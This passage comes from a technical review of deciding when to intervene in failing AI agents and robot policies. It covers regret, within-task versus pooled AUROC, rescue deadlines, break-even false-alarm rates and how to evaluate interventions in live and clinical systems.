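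The policies in this comparison differ in their inputs as well as their training targets. The value-based policy uses all the features of the history, while the failure-based policy uses one score, so the result doesn't show how much each difference contributed. The value-based policy also barely beat quitting every task at the first decision, which would have scored −0.010. With failures penalized this heavily, a team would gain little by attempting these tasks.

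### Where the gain was small

Predicting the value of intervening can help only if the intervention works in some states and the failure score doesn't separate those states from others that need a different action. On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, regret was 0.245 with failure-based decisions and 0.169 with value-based ones. It also fell from 0.423 to 0.394 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 0.436 to 0.417 on HotpotQA, though the HotpotQA difference could be due to chance.

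In both question sets, the intervention only asked the same model to answer again with a calculator or a search tool. To test whether this weak intervention limited the gain, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with one that always gave the right answer. The gain rose from 0.028 to 0.127 on GSM8K but only from 0.043 to 0.052 on HotpotQA. The weak intervention probably explains the small gain on GSM8K, while on HotpotQA the failure score seems to have already provided most of the information needed to decide when to intervene.

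If an intervention always works, the true probability of failure, p, is also enough to decide when to intervene, because the earlier rule for a perfect fallback, p > c/L, applies. In this test, a wrong answer was worth 1.5 less than a right one and intervening reduced the value by 0.1, so the system should intervene whenever p is above 1/15. Any remaining gain must come from better estimates or thresholds.

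A different problem arises when the helper can do only part of the job. When the ALFWorld expert stopped after two steps, a score trained on the utility of intervening had a regret of 0.316, worse than the failure score's 0.232. Predicting the utility of both continuing and intervening lowered regret to 0.106. These results come from six small experiments, but they suggest that predicting both values is better when the helper is limited.

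Like the copied runs in the previous section, the method needs an environment that developers can restore exactly. Running both branches took about twice as long as letting the agent continue. But developers may not need to run every branch. In a separate test with four actions, running only a quarter of the extra branches, chosen where the model was least certain, preserved 92% of the gain.

### Detecting an error and predicting a benefit

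The ALFWorld experiment by Xiao and colleagues, which raised success by 3 points, is a second test of the idea. Their intervention was a refresh, in which the agent looks at its surroundings again. On 106 tasks, refreshing rescued 17 runs and spoiled 10 when the agent had received an out-of-date observation. When the observation was correct, refreshing rescued 2 and spoiled 6.

Their policy estimated the probability of success without a refresh, p₀, and with one, p₁. It refreshed only if an error seemed likely and the possible rescue outweighed the possible harm:

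(1 − p₀)p₁ ≥ λp₀(1 − p₁).

With λ = 1, this means p₁ must be at least p₀. The researchers set λ to 2, which makes the policy less likely to risk a run that is going well.

A simpler policy that refreshed whenever an error detector raised an alarm gained 2 points while refreshing at nearly the same overall rate. The 1-point difference between the two policies has a 95% interval from −0.67 to 2.67, so the experiment doesn't establish that predicting the benefit was better than detecting the error. An error detector may do nearly as well when the intervention is designed to fix the error it detects.

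Agents also correct many errors themselves. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using websites and desktop software. The agents resolved 725 of them without help. The median time to recover was two steps in one group of tasks and three in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 66% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 46%, so the case for waiting depends on the model.

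Duan and colleagues also trained a predictor of which errors an agent would fix. It identified between 59% and 75% of the unresolved errors, depending on the model. However, they did not intervene on any errors, and a helper may also be unable to fix an error that the agent cannot fix.

### Hard tasks and bad runs

A failure predictor can also score well by identifying hard tasks, which is a particular problem when the response to an alarm is to restart the run. If a restart is just another attempt, its chance of success is the agent's usual success rate on that task. A monitor that detects only the task's difficulty would predict the same rate for the current run, so restarting has no expected benefit, even before counting the extra time and compute. A restart is justified only if the monitor detects evidence that this run is going worse than the agent's usual attempt.

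*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Within either task its AUROC is 0.50, because all ten runs get the same score.

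Pooled AUROC, calculated over all runs together, is a weighted average:

A_pooled = w·A_within + (1 − w)·A_cross.

Here w is the share of pairs of failed and successful runs in which both runs come from the same model on the same task. In the two-task example w is 18%, but in the large collections the researchers studied it was below 0.07%. Pooled AUROC therefore barely measures whether a monitor can distinguish a failed run from a successful run of the same task.

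The figures below are for about 80,000 runs of a coding agent. Fewer runs lasted long enough to appear in the later rows.

| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Task's failure rate, nothing from the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 5 turns of the run | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

To test how useful such a signal is, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget. Stopping runs after five turns to spend the tokens elsewhere helped only when within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. The early monitors they tested reached 0.50 to 0.55. The signal was stronger later in a run and for weaker agents, so these results are evidence mainly against early alarms on capable agents.

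Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, match the response to the cause of a failure. A hard issue calls for stopping or asking a person, a weak model for switching to a stronger one, and a bad run for a retry. They studied 2,840 runs by seven models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. A score based only on how many of 16 other models failed an issue had an AUROC of 0.92, while predictors that read the run had about 0.62. Adding one of those predictors to issue difficulty and model identity changed AUROC by −0.001 (90% interval −0.003 to 0.000).

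Most of their predictors were simple models of word frequencies, so a better predictor might find more. Bad runs do exist, since in a separate collection of repeated attempts by two older models, 42% of the variation in outcomes was between runs of the same model on the same issue.

An alarm based on difficulty can flag the wrong runs to retry. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 10% success rate. Then 90% of failures are on hard tasks, where a retry works only 10% of the time. The alarm flags the failures on hard tasks and misses those on easy tasks, which a retry would fix 90% of the time.

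The two papers, which share an author, propose several tests:

- Report within-task AUROC beside the pooled figure, along with the share of pairs that come from the same task.
- Compare the monitor with scores that ignore what the agent did, such as task difficulty, model identity and run length.
- Test at a fixed number of turns. A checkpoint at 25% of a run reveals its final length, which nobody knows while the agent is working. For one predictor, this raised AUROC from 0.566 to 0.630.
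- Judge an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and give every policy the same number of attempts or tokens.
- Before switching models, check that the apparent benefit exceeds chance. The best single model solved 76.8% of the issues and at least one of the seven solved 86.8%, but simulations without any model-specific strengths produced gaps just as large.

### When a failure score is enough

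A developer can train a failure score on ordinary logs with known outcomes, without replaying anything. The score is also enough to decide when to intervene if continuing is best in every low-risk state and the same intervention is best in every high-risk state.

This happens, for example, when an intervention always removes the same share of the expected harm. *CASEL* (2026), which describes a method for deciding when an agent's actions need checking, makes this assumption in its simulator. If the expected harm is r and a share γ remains after the intervention, the benefit is (1 − γ)r. An intervention that costs c is worthwhile when r exceeds the threshold c/(1 − γ). If it removes 80% of the harm and costs 4, the threshold is 5. This threshold rule fails when γ varies between states with the same risk, as it does for the looping agent and the one that deleted its file.

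Chow's rule also suits the decision to withhold a finished answer, because the answer's value doesn't depend on how the run reached it. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) uses the rule to decide whether to deliver the final answers of agents that turn medical questions into database queries. There is no such simple rule for stopping a run early, because the run might still have produced an answer worth delivering.

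A failure score can also help if the system responds better to alarms. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the source of the RestartSmart results described earlier, uses a monitor that predicts only failure. In every 100 runs, the monitor stopped about 23 that would have failed and 16 that would have succeeded. Restarting from nothing rescued about 4.6 of the failing runs and lost 4.4 of the successful ones, which is close to what one would expect if the alarms mostly marked hard tasks. With the same alarms, letting the new attempt use the old edits rescued about 6.6 and lost 1.4.

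That gain required 44% more tokens than running the agent without a monitor. If the aim is only to save money, stopping the run may be enough. With a stricter threshold, meant to stop about 5% of successful runs, the monitor saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens across four models.

Before replacing a failure score, a developer can take a sample of high-risk points and run each available action from them. If the same action works best at almost all of them, the score is good enough. If the best action varies, the developer can check whether the run's history helps predict it better than the score alone. Across 84 experimental settings, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between that improvement in prediction and the gain from value-based decisions, though part of the correlation arises because both depend on the same features.

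## Counting late alarms and the cost of stopping a robot

A robot has to react to an alarm while the task can still be rescued, and stopping the robot takes time even when the alarm is right. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in simulation. They saved the state of each run at regular points and tried different reactions from the same saved state, much as Zhang and colleagues did with language-model agents.

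Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, controlled the simulated robot arms. The researchers ran two of these models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, 1,562 times in total. Of these runs, 262 failed, all by reaching the 220-step limit. The researchers then ran 128,340 branches from the saved points. The main results come from 481 runs of each model on altered versions of the tasks, for instance with sensor noise.

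### The rescue deadline

Let Q(s_t, a) be the probability that reaction a, started from the robot's state at step t, completes the task in the time left. The rescue deadline is the latest step t at which

max_a Q(s_t, a) ≥ τ.

The researchers mainly used τ = 0.5, so the deadline is the last saved point from which some available reaction succeeds at least half the time. A run with no such point has no deadline.

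They estimated each probability from 4 branches, or 16 when the result was close to the threshold, and deliberately used a low estimate. In effect, at least 3 of 4 branches or 10 of 16 had to succeed.

They tried two reactions. In the first, the model continued. In the second, a scripted recovery, the arm paused, sometimes lowered and released what it was holding, backed away, and returned control to the model. The table shows how many failed runs had a rescue deadline under each reaction.

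| Condition | Failed runs | Continue | Scripted recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, altered tasks | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, altered tasks | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT weakened by noise | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT weakened by more noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the first condition, 34 of the 66 failures had a deadline when either reaction was allowed. Of the 13 runs that had a deadline under both reactions, the deadline was later with recovery in 11 and earlier in 2, with a median shift of 40 steps.

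Continuing can rescue a failed run only because the branches differ from the original run, mostly through small random changes that the researchers added to the arm's movements. Without those changes, continuing rescued none of the 61 failures they could replay exactly, but 31 of those failures still had a deadline for recovery.

Recovery made things worse in both weakened conditions, and for π0.5 it moved the median deadline from step 90 to step 70. One likely reason is that the recovery script uses 20 or 30 of the remaining steps and can release an object that the robot was holding properly.

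The deadline also depends on the time limit. In a side test with π0.5, the researchers gave each branch a fresh time limit instead of the steps remaining from the original 220. In 29 of 55 cases, this changed whether the failure had a deadline, but they ran the test before correcting an error in how they replayed sensor noise.

Reacting earlier is not always better. When the researchers retested 20 failures with more branches, the success rate of recovery rose and fell over the run in 8 of them, so an alarm before the deadline can still come when recovery is less likely to succeed.

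For OpenVLA-OFT on the altered tasks, the median deadline for continuing was step 44 of 220. In runs where the robot later dropped an object, the deadline came a median of 34 steps before the drop, so a run can be impossible to save before anything visibly goes wrong.

Every real monitor raised its alarm after this deadline in more than half of the runs that had both an alarm and a deadline. A random alarm would also have come too late in about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's rescuable failures, so a high share of late alarms does not by itself show that a monitor's timing is poor. A tester should therefore compare how often a monitor's alarms are late with how often random alarms would be late on the same runs.

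### The break-even false-alarm rate

Even a timely alarm may not be worth acting on. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated whether it is worth stopping the robot, resetting the scene and starting a new attempt. They measured all costs in resets and assumed that a typical successful run takes a tenth as long as a reset.

A failing run will need a reset anyway, so stopping it early saves only the rest of its running time. A false alarm adds a reset and another attempt. The two balance at the break-even false-alarm rate:

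f* = [p/(1 − p)] × d·c·(T_f − t_d) / (Δ + C_never),

where Δ = 1 + c·(t_fa − T_s).

These are the paper's inputs for a monitor that raises an alarm when the arm has hardly moved for a while:

| | Meaning | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Share of runs that fail | 0.1372 | 0.1143 |
| d | Share of failures with an alarm | 0.879 | 0.519 |
| T_f | Length of a failed run, in steps | 220 | 220 |
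| t_d | Average alarm step in failures | 133.0 | 129.3 |
| t_fa | Average step of a false alarm | 61.9 | 62.7 |
| T_s | Natural length of the successful runs it stops | 116.0 | 128.87 |
| c | Cost of one step, in resets | 0.1/97 | 0.1/112 |
| C_never | Cost per completed task without intervention | 0.2972 | 0.2551 |
| f* | Break-even false-alarm rate | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| f | Actual false-alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |

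For OpenVLA-OFT, stopping a detected failure saves 87 steps, worth 0.090 resets. A false alarm costs 0.944 + 0.297 = 1.241 resets, which cancels the savings from about 14 detected failures. The break-even rate is

f* = 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.090 / 1.241 ≈ 0.0101.

In 1,000 runs, 137 fail and the monitor stops about 121 of them, which saves 10.8 resets. It also stops about 63 of the 863 runs that would have succeeded, which loses 77.7 resets. The net loss is 67 resets, or 0.084 for each of the 800 tasks the robot completes. The paper reports 0.0835, with a 95% interval from 0.029 to 0.139.

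Even a detector that raised an alarm at step zero in every failing run would save only 220 steps each time, or 0.227 resets. The break-even rate would then be between 2.78% and 3.32% for OpenVLA-OFT, depending on which successful runs the detector stopped and when. For π0.5 it would be between 2.02% and 2.39%.

The result does not depend much on the assumed value of time. The monitor still produced a net loss when a typical successful run counted as half a reset, though the loss fell to 0.055. If that trend continued, the loss would reach zero when a successful run counted as about 1.3 resets, so a reset would have to be quicker than the task itself. That is unlikely for many physical robots. In *Imagining Recovery* (2026), a robot arm needed a median of 46.6 seconds, including planning, just to pick up one object and put it somewhere else.

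### Good detection scores, no proven savings

The researchers tested five monitors, giving 15 combinations of monitor and test set. The five were the arm-movement monitor, one that detected jerky commands, one that measured disagreement among the actions the model might take, and two small networks that took the model's internal values as input, following the design of *SAFE* (2025). A monitor passed a test if its 95% interval lay entirely on the favourable side of the reference.

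| Test | Passes out of 15 |
|---|---|
| AUROC over the whole run | 15 |
| AUROC in an early part of the run, set for each task | 9 |
| AUROC before step 100 | 11 |
| Precision and speed of detection | 15 |
| Alarm before the rescue deadline | 11 |
| Lower cost than random alarms at the same rate | 5 |
| Lower cost than never intervening | 0 |

The first five rows total 61 passes in 75 tests of detection and timing, but the tests overlap, so the results are not independent. The zero in the last row means that no monitor showed a clear saving, not that all of them did harm.

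The alarms about arm movement came late. One internal-values monitor had a target false-alarm rate of 5%, but it raised false alarms on 26.5% of successful runs and did worse than never intervening by about half a reset per task. The disagreement monitor had a false-alarm rate of only 2.3% and did worse than never intervening by an estimated 0.024 resets per task.

Choosing thresholds by cost did not clearly help. In five of eight cases, the threshold with the lowest cost on the validation data produced no alarms on the test data. Replacing the reset with scripted recovery reduced the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but again no monitor did clearly better than never intervening on the two main sets of runs.

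Beating random alarms was a poor test of a monitor's usefulness. When the researchers reversed the arm-movement monitor's score, so that the least suspicious runs scored as the most suspicious, it beat random alarms on all four test sets.

Another rule used no sensors and stopped every run still going at step 168. Its cost was 0.004 resets higher than that of never intervening, with an interval that included zero, while the arm-movement monitor's cost was 0.084 resets higher. Most successful runs had probably finished by step 168, so the rule interrupted few of them.

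An internal-values monitor saved resets in three of six evaluations on the weakened models, where failures were more common. The largest saving was 0.043 resets per task, in a condition where 34% of runs failed. None of these savings counted as a pass in the table, probably because that comparison resampled whole tasks instead of single runs.

### When every failure is a timeout

All 262 failures ran to the time limit, while successful runs stopped as soon as the robot finished. Counting steps was therefore enough to separate the two, with an AUROC of 1.000 on every validation set. The arm-movement monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when the researchers looked only at an early part of each run.

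Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, found the same problem in other robot benchmarks. On the PushT task, a clock reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on failures and on successes) of 0.971, while a published failure detector reached 0.712. They then ran 816 new simulated episodes with another model, changing only whether an episode ended at success. Ending episodes at success raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 0.500 to 0.965.

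They also give a formula for the best balanced accuracy that any rule based only on elapsed time can reach:

½(1 + D).

Here D is the largest gap, at any step, between the share of successful runs and the share of failed runs that have ended. If 90% of successful runs and no failed runs have ended by some step, a clock can reach 0.95. This limit was at least 0.76 in 21 of the 25 published sets of runs that Li and colleagues checked. A tester can calculate the limit before running any monitor, then compare monitors only on runs still going at the same step.

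A robot can legitimately use elapsed time, and a clock can be a sensible way to catch timeouts. But a high score over whole runs does not show that a monitor detected anything going wrong.

### Adding harm to the cost

The cost model in *RESCUE* counts only time and resets. That suits a simulated robot that runs out of time, but a real robot may break something before then. The following extension uses the same inputs but is not part of the paper.

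Let H be the harm, in resets, that a failure causes and an alarm prevents. Each detected failure then saves an extra H. The cost of never intervening also rises, because the robot fails an average of p/(1 − p) times for each task it completes. The break-even rate becomes

f*_H = [p/(1 − p)] × d·[c·(T_f − t_d) + H] / [Δ + C_never + H·p/(1 − p)].

With H = 1 for OpenVLA-OFT, this is

0.159 × 0.879 × 1.090 / 1.400 ≈ 0.109.

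| Harm per failure, in resets | Break-even rate, OpenVLA-OFT | Break-even rate, π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.45% |
| 0.5 | 6.2% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 10.9% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 18.7% | 9.6% |
| Actual false-alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |

Acting on these alarms loses more than it saves only if the harm of a failure, H, is below about 0.60 resets for OpenVLA-OFT or 1.36 for π0.5. If H is one reset, acting on the alarms is therefore worthwhile for OpenVLA-OFT but not for π0.5, whose monitor misses nearly half of the failures. Where a failure can damage goods or equipment, a team has to estimate H before applying this result.

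The calculation assumes that every alarm in a failing run comes before the harm. With H = 1, the OpenVLA-OFT monitor would need to raise the alarm before the harm in about 64% of the failures it detects to break even. Its average alarm comes at step 133, so it would be of little use against a robot that usually drops things at step 80. If a sudden stop can cause damage, the expected damage from a false alarm also has to be added to Δ.

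### Measuring whether an alarm comes in time

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, developed the measure of precision and speed used in the 15 comparisons. For each failed run, they record the time of the first alarm as a fraction of the time limit, or 1 if there is no alarm. If two failures trigger alarms at 0.2 and 0.5 and a third triggers none, the average penalised detection time is 0.57. They then calculate the area under a curve relating this time to precision at different thresholds. A lower area is better.

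The measure can separate monitors that look identical on detection alone. On a kitchen task with a real robot, two detectors both had a perfect precision-recall score but penalised detection scores of 0.20 and 0.25. However, any earlier alarm improves the score, whether or not it makes a rescue possible. Moving an alarm from 0.4 to 0.3 improves the score by the same amount whether the rescue deadline is at 0.35 or 0.1.

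Seligmann and colleagues avoid labelling the moment of failure because they consider it arbitrary when a robot can retry. *FailureSpot* (2026) labels it as the first moment when the robot stops making meaningful progress. This lets evaluators score an alarm against the start of the trouble, but the last chance to fix it may be earlier or later.

In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) measured that last chance directly for a robot carrying objects on a tray at full speed, both in simulation and on real robots. They replayed each run that ended in a drop and used binary search to find the last step at which an emergency stop kept the object on the tray. The search assumes that if stopping works at one time, it also works at any earlier time, which may not hold if braking hard can itself throw the object off.

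In this evaluation, an alarm after the last useful moment counts as a false positive, so late alarms don't affect recall. The monitor's precision was 0.944 and its recall 0.985 in one set of real-robot tests. If a monitor warned of 60 drops in time and 40 too late, and missed none, its recall would be 100% even though 40 objects would fall. The late alarms would lower its precision, but so would ordinary false alarms, so precision alone doesn't show how many alarms were late.

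Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CheckVLA*, included the time the reaction takes. Their simulated robot plans up to 50 actions at once and normally carries them out without looking at new images. The monitor predicts what the camera should see if the actions are working and raises an alarm when the images differ too much. The model then rewrites the rest of the plan. An alarm counts as timely only if it comes after the trouble starts and the new plan is ready before the point at which none of the tested repairs would work:

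start of trouble ≤ alarm, and alarm + delay < last chance.

When the researchers disturbed the robot on purpose, the monitor raised a timely alarm in 77.9% of failures, and it raised false alarms in 4.8% of ordinary successful runs. But one repair prevented only 16.9% of the failures that would have occurred without it, and it caused 2.8% of the runs that would have succeeded to fail.

With further repairs allowed, the robot completed 55.8% of the disturbed tasks if a new plan was ready immediately, 47.6% if it took three control steps and 31.4% if it took ten. Ignoring the alarm and waiting for the next scheduled plan gave 34.0%, which was better than responding with a ten-step delay.

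### Reactions that cost less than a reset

Liu and colleagues also tested their system on runs without deliberate disturbances. The success rate was 61.4% without intervention, 64.8% when the robot replanned at regular intervals and 68.9% when it acted on alarms. Acting on alarms rescued 21.6% of failing runs and spoiled 2.7% of successful ones. Interventions with those rates help whenever more than about 11% of runs would otherwise fail, by the formula for paired runs, and 38.6% of runs failed here without intervention.

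These results don't contradict *RESCUE*, because the robot here failed more often and a false alarm led to a new plan instead of a complete restart. The comparison also counted only completed tasks, so it doesn't show whether the gain was worth the extra computing time.

An even simpler reaction is to move the arm back the way it came and let the model try again. Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, tested this with three models on long simulated tasks. Steps spent moving back counted towards the time limit.

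| Model | Success without intervention | Success with retreat | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% |

The researchers chose the settings partly using the same runs. On runs they had not used to choose them, the gain was about the same for the first two models, but for π0.5 it was 0.7 points instead of 1.6.

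One setting for π0.5, which combined a lower alarm threshold with retreats of 50 to 150 steps, reduced success by 1.9 points. With the same threshold and a fixed retreat of 50 steps, success rose by 0.8 points. Landeg and Tambe suggest that the longer retreats used up too much of the time limit, though their experiment does not isolate that cause.

Under the weighting in *RESCUE*, moving back for 50 steps and repeating them would count as about 0.10 resets, a twelfth as much as a false reset, as long as the robot still finishes the task. A team can therefore tolerate many more false alarms with this reaction, except on tasks the robot almost always completes. On one set of shorter tasks, π0.5 succeeded 124 times for every failure, so spoiling 1% of its successes would lose more completed tasks than rescuing every failure would gain.

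## Judging interventions in a live system

A drive on a public road can't be rerun the way a simulation can. If a car rejects a speed-limit reading and uses the map's limit instead, nobody sees what the car would have done with the rejected reading. Wrong readings that the car accepts may also go unnoticed, because most misread signs don't cause an accident or a complaint.

### Selective labels

Researchers call the missing outcomes of rejected cases the selective-labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant misses a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. Because judges choose whom to release, the released defendants are not a random sample, and a program that predicts risk well for them may do worse on those who were detained.

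The same gap appears when a monitor filters a system's outputs. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 20% of foggy images, but the monitor rejects so many of those errors that only 5% of the accepted outputs for foggy images are wrong. A team that studies only accepted outputs could conclude that the classifier works well in fog and switch the monitor off. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) describes the general effect, in which hidden outcomes can make the relation between inputs and results appear to have changed when it has not.

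*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes a label that exists but stays hidden from one that exists only if the decision-maker accepts the case. A rejected speed-limit reading involves both. An engineer can check the saved picture to see whether the reading was right, but whether acting on it would have caused a collision depends on a drive that never took place. After a rejection, a team can therefore establish overall correctness but can only estimate the benefit, usually by comparing groups of similar cases.

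### Running the monitor silently

Medical researchers use the term "silent trial" for running a system on live inputs without letting it act, as in the earlier check of false-alarm rates. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) recommends silent trials for uses that include choosing thresholds and checking that a system fits into daily work. Because the team rejects no outputs during the trial, it can see what happens after both flagged and unflagged outputs.

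A silent trial shows only what happens without the reaction. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) explains that running software for reading tissue samples silently can measure its accuracy and speed on incoming cases, but cannot directly establish that it saves pathologists time. If the fallback only gives an answer, a team can run it silently too. A car could record the speed limit from its map at every alarm, and engineers could later check whether the map or the classifier was right. Braking can't be tested this way, because its effects on traffic appear only when the car brakes.

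*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 trials published from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical scores such as AUROC, but far fewer described checking the outputs against the facts of each case at the hospital.

### Auditing rejected and accepted outputs

Once the monitor is acting, reviewers can still check a random sample of outputs from each side of the threshold. In this invented example, a system handles 100,000 outputs in a month:

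| | Outputs | Reviewed | Found wrong | Estimated total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 2,000 | 400 | 120 (30%) | 600 |
| Accepted | 98,000 | 1,000 | 5 (0.5%) | 490 |

The monitor stopped about 600 of an estimated 1,090 errors, a recall of 55%.

The estimate of missed errors is rough because it depends on five errors, found when reviewers checked 1,000 of the 98,000 accepted outputs. The 95% interval for the error rate runs from 0.16% to 1.16%, or between about 160 and 1,140 missed errors. With 600 errors stopped, recall could be anywhere from 34% to 79%. Even if the reviewers had found no errors in their sample, the full 98,000 could still have contained nearly 300.

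A team can get a better estimate from the same amount of work by reviewing more of the outputs that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 8,000 accepted outputs are in that range and 4% of them are wrong. The team reviews 300 of these and 700 of the other 90,000 accepted outputs, then counts each error in the first group as about 27 errors and each one in the second as about 129. The standard error of the estimated total number of errors falls from about 220 to about 170. The gain is modest because the second group is so large that even a very low error rate adds many errors.

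Reviewers' mistakes matter most when errors are rare. If 5 of about 1,000 answers were wrong and reviewers also marked 1% of the right answers as errors, they would add about 10 false errors to the 5 real ones and triple the estimate. A second reviewer should therefore check every reported error, and neither reviewer should know whether the monitor raised an alarm.

An audit can also compare the rejected outputs with the fallback's answers if the system saves both. Suppose the fallback replaced 70 of the 120 wrong outputs with right answers, and 20 of the 280 right outputs with wrong ones. Rejection then produced a net gain of 50 right answers in the sample, or about 250 in the month. This paired comparison, which testers also use on benchmarks, counts only whether answers are right or wrong. Some monitors block a request before the model has answered, so the team has to generate the missing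 answer later, without delivering it.

Experts can also guess at consequences, with less certainty. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions can prevent anyone from learning whether a patient would have recovered. The paper uses standard scores for patients with clear outcomes and expert judgments, which it calls imperfect, for the rest. Keeping the two groups separate lets readers see how much of a result depends on guesses.

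### Withholding the reaction at random

The most direct way to measure the benefit of acting on alarms is to ignore a random share of them and compare the outcomes of the two groups. Random choice makes the groups alike, on average, in everything else. The system should make this choice when an alarm is raised, because outputs that raise no alarm get the same treatment either way and only add noise.

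If the system in the audit example ignored 5% of its 2,000 alarms, it would let through about 30 wrong outputs a month. That may be acceptable for a product search but not for an aircraft. With only 100 ignored alarms, a 30% rate of bad outcomes would also have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Accidents are usually far too rare to measure this way.

When ignoring alarms would be dangerous, a team can choose at random between two reactions that both seem safe, such as using the map's speed limit and asking the driver. It can also limit the experiment to alarms just above the threshold. If the threshold was set by weighing the harm from each kind of error, accepting and rejecting are about equally harmful there. The result applies only to those borderline cases.

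Existing differences between decision-makers can sometimes replace an experiment. Lenient judges release many defendants whom stricter judges would detain, so their records include what some of those defendants did after release. Lakkaraju and colleagues base an evaluation method on this. Similarly, a company whose vehicles run at different thresholds can use the more permissive vehicles to learn what happens when a vehicle acts on outputs that the others would reject. The comparison is fair only if the vehicles drive in similar conditions.

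### Replaying logged events

A team can also load recorded events into a simulator and run each one with and without the intervention. This puts nobody at risk, and the team can repeat a rare event many times with small changes. But after the first changed action, the log no longer shows what other people would have done, so the simulator has to predict it. The team can check the simulator by replaying events in which the real system did intervene and comparing the results with what happened, but this doesn't test the simulated runs without the intervention.

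Off-policy evaluation uses only existing logs to estimate the effect of a different policy. *AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends it, along with silent trials, as preparation for an expensive randomised trial. One common version weights each logged event in inverse proportion to how often the system took that action in similar situations. If the system ignored 5% of alarms at random, each ignored alarm counts as 20 when the team estimates what would happen if the system ignored them all. If the system acted on every alarm, the log contains no ignored alarms, and the method cannot estimate the effect of ignoring them without further assumptions. Ignoring even a small share of alarms at random therefore makes later logs much more useful.

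### Hospital trials of alerts

Some of the best field evidence comes from hospitals, where researchers have randomised alerts and recorded patient outcomes. These alerts go to clinicians, who decide what to do, so the results are more relevant to warnings than to automatic rejection of a model's output.

In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested a pop-up alert in a trial of 6,030 patients at six hospitals in the north-eastern United States. Acute kidney injury is a sudden decline in kidney function that doctors often miss. A fixed rule detected it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The software randomly assigned each patient who met the rule to a visible alert, which appeared when a clinician opened the patient's record, or to a silent one, which it only logged.

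The detection was almost perfect by the rule's own standard. Only 11 patients turned out not to have the condition, because of laboratory errors. These were the results within 14 days, with the death rates for teaching hospitals calculated from the published counts:

| | Visible alert | Silent alert |
|---|---|---|
| Worse kidney injury, dialysis or death | 21.3% | 20.9% |
| Death, all six hospitals | 8.9% | 8.9% |
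| Death, four teaching hospitals | 7.9% | 9.0% |
| Death, two non-teaching hospitals | 15.6% | 8.6% |

The alerts did change clinicians' behavior. Orders for intravenous fluids rose from 34.8% to 38.4% of patients, and staff recorded the condition in 70% of cases instead of 63%. Consultations with kidney specialists did not increase. Wilson and colleagues point out that the condition as a whole has no proven treatment, so even an accurate alert may prompt unnecessary or harmful care.

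The deaths at the two non-teaching hospitals are worrying but hard to interpret. Among 765 patients, 59 died with the visible alert and 33 with the silent one. The researchers had planned to compare hospitals, but they grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the results. They looked for a cause in fluids, drugs and the number of other alerts but found none, and they treat the result as a hypothesis for further study. Still, the death rate with silent alerts matched the rate at the same hospitals two years earlier, so an unusually healthy comparison group is a less likely explanation. The ethics boards had waived patients' consent because the alert seemed to carry little risk, but Wilson and colleagues say that assumption "proved incorrect".

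Later studies also found that kidney alerts changed care more than survival. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 2,208 patients that combined an alert with a set of recommended treatments. Doctors intervened more often, but patients did no better. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths, though fewer patients got worse.

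Alerts based on machine learning have had mixed results too. The most favourable trial tested CONCERN, a model that estimates a patient's risk of deteriorating from nurses' record-keeping. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024; journal version 2025), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomised 74 hospital units to display its score or not. With the score, 181 of 33,024 hospital stays (0.55%) ended in a death that the analysis counted, compared with 265 of 27,869 (0.95%) without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk was 35.6% lower with the score.

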